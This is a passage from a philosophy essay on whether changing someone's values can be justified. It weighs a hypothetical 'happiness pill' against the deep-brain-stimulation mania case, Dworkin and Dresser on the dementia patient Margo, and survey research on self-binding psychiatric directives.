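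The idea that treatment restores people's earlier values is also an assumption. The researchers asked patients whether they had needed to be in hospital, not what they had cared about before they fell ill. To tell whether treatment restored a patient's values or replaced them, one would have to compare a record of those values from before the illness with what the patient cares about afterwards. The impressions of relatives and doctors are a poor substitute, because people tend to see changes they approve of as the true self emerging.

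Some patients may have few earlier values for treatment to restore. A woman of thirty who developed anorexia at thirteen has no adult values from before her illness, and the illness has affected most of the choices through which she might have formed them since. If treatment makes food matter less to her and friends matter more, it may have given her new values. Many people would still think the treatment justified if she was starving, but they would have to appeal to the danger to her life or her inability to decide, rather than claim that treatment restored her earlier self.

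### A patient who chose mania

In 2004 Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old Dutch patient with severe Parkinson's disease who had electrodes implanted to stimulate an area deep in his brain. With the stimulator on, he could move, but he was manic, and drugs didn't control the mania. He ran up serious debts and was no longer competent to decide about his treatment. With the stimulator off, he was lucid and competent but so disabled that he couldn't leave his bed.

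His doctors found no stimulator setting that let him move without making him manic. He could leave it off and live in a nursing home, with a clear mind but hardly able to move, or have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital, able to move but manic. They asked him to choose while the stimulator was off. He chose to have it on, and went to the psychiatric hospital.

This was a terrible choice, but his consent was as valid as a cancer patient's consent to chemotherapy. He was competent, he knew what would happen to his mind, and he agreed before it happened. If he had chosen the nursing home, his doctors couldn't have justified switching the stimulator on by pointing to how pleased he was afterward.

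The doctors had a principled reason to ask the man when he was without stimulation, because only then was he competent to answer. That reason doesn't help to choose between the woman's judgements before and after the pill, because she was competent both times. Anyone who thinks her earlier judgement should decide the matter needs another argument. One is that the man who forced the pill on her could have asked only the earlier woman, and couldn't have been serving the wishes of someone with the new values, because no such person existed yet.

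The stimulator restored his movement, which he had wanted all along, but it also took away his judgement. He accepted that loss in order to move, whereas the woman wanted nothing the pill offered.

### Margo's earlier wishes

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had met and written about. She was remarkably happy. She enjoyed her mystery novels, though she seemed to skip about in them at random, and she loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches.

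Dworkin asked us to suppose that Margo had signed a document years earlier, while competent, saying that if she developed Alzheimer's disease she should receive no treatment for any other life-threatening illness. She now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure. Should her doctors give them to her?

Dworkin thought that respecting Margo's autonomy meant following her last competent decision. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests in living a life that is good by one's own convictions. Margo once cared a great deal about the shape of her life, including how it ended. He held that her life can still go better or worse by those convictions, even though she can no longer think about it. He also thought that the right to autonomy protects people's ability to direct their lives by their own values. Margo has lost that ability, so in his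 view she can't make a new decision that overrides the earlier one.

Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She pointed out that few people think carefully about life with dementia before they sign such documents, and that they can't revise them once they find out what it is like. Some people also take each day as it comes rather than living by a plan for their whole life. It is also doubtful how much authority the earlier Margo has if little of her mind carries over to the later one. Above all, the later Margo enjoys her life, and Dresser thought doctors should give more weight to her present interests.

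If Dworkin is right, the woman's old convictions can still affect how well her life goes after the pill, much as her old desires do on the preference-affecting view. But his argument wouldn't justify her husband in forcing an antidote on her. Margo's earlier decision binds others because she can't make a new one, but the woman can still direct her life after the pill by her new values.

Dresser was asking how to treat somebody who has already changed. The man with the pill also wants to put a contented later person ahead of an earlier person's wishes, but her arguments don't settle whether he may cause the change. One can think that doctors should give Margo, who already has Alzheimer's disease, the antibiotics and also that it would be monstrous to give a healthy woman a drug that made her happy and demented.

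He could borrow Dresser's point about ignorance and say that the woman doesn't really know what she is refusing. This objection is weaker against her refusal than against Margo's document, because she can change her mind and take the pill next year, though she will have lost some happiness by then if she was wrong about it. If Margo was wrong about dementia, she will lose a life she enjoys because of the document, and she will never be able to correct the mistake.

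### Asking in advance to be overruled

Some psychiatric patients want doctors to overrule their refusals during a future crisis. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke et al., 2022) describes documents in which people consent in advance to involuntary admission and treatment. These are also called "Ulysses contracts", after Odysseus, who ordered his crew to keep him bound even if he begged for release. Dutch law has provided for them since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham et al., 2023).

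Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey of people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. Respondents said whether a person's advance plan should hold even if that person no longer agrees with it during an episode of illness. Of the 932 respondents who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 719 (77 per cent) thought this was definitely or probably a good idea, and 90 (10 per cent) thought it wasn't.

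The researchers then studied the reasons that 565 of them gave. Of the 463 who favoured the directives, 411 said that illness distorts their thinking or decisions. Of the 565, 193 said they had been compulsorily detained at least once, and 165 of those 193 (85 per cent) favoured the directives.

These figures probably exaggerate the support among people with bipolar disorder in general. Only about 5.6 per cent of the mailing list completed the survey, which included a version for carers. People who dislike psychiatry may also be less likely to join such a list. The question opened with the statement that some people think the idea is good, which may have encouraged agreement.

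Sixty-five of the 565 were against the directives, and 26 of them said that their thinking when unwell is still valid. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Another enjoyed being manic, felt productive, and made important life changes that would be impossible in hospital. This person regarded depression as far more destructive, but expected psychiatrists to insist on treating the mania anyway. For someone like this, treating a manic episode may not restore what they really care about, because they also value the mania when they are well.

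A self-binding directive could give the man with the pill permission beforehand, which later approval can't. Suppose the woman had once wanted the pill and signed a document telling him to force it on her if she lost her nerve. By the time he arrives, she has reconsidered and refuses. Gergel and colleagues found that most respondents seemed to assume that a directive would take effect only when they could no longer decide for themselves. The woman can still decide for herself, so she is more like Jessica at the edge of the canyon, and on Sun's view she has withdrawn her consent.

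Most people who gave reasons for wanting these directives wanted doctors to act on the values they have when they are well, and to protect those values from a change in their minds. The woman wanted the same protection when she refused the pill, so these reasons don't favour the pill either.
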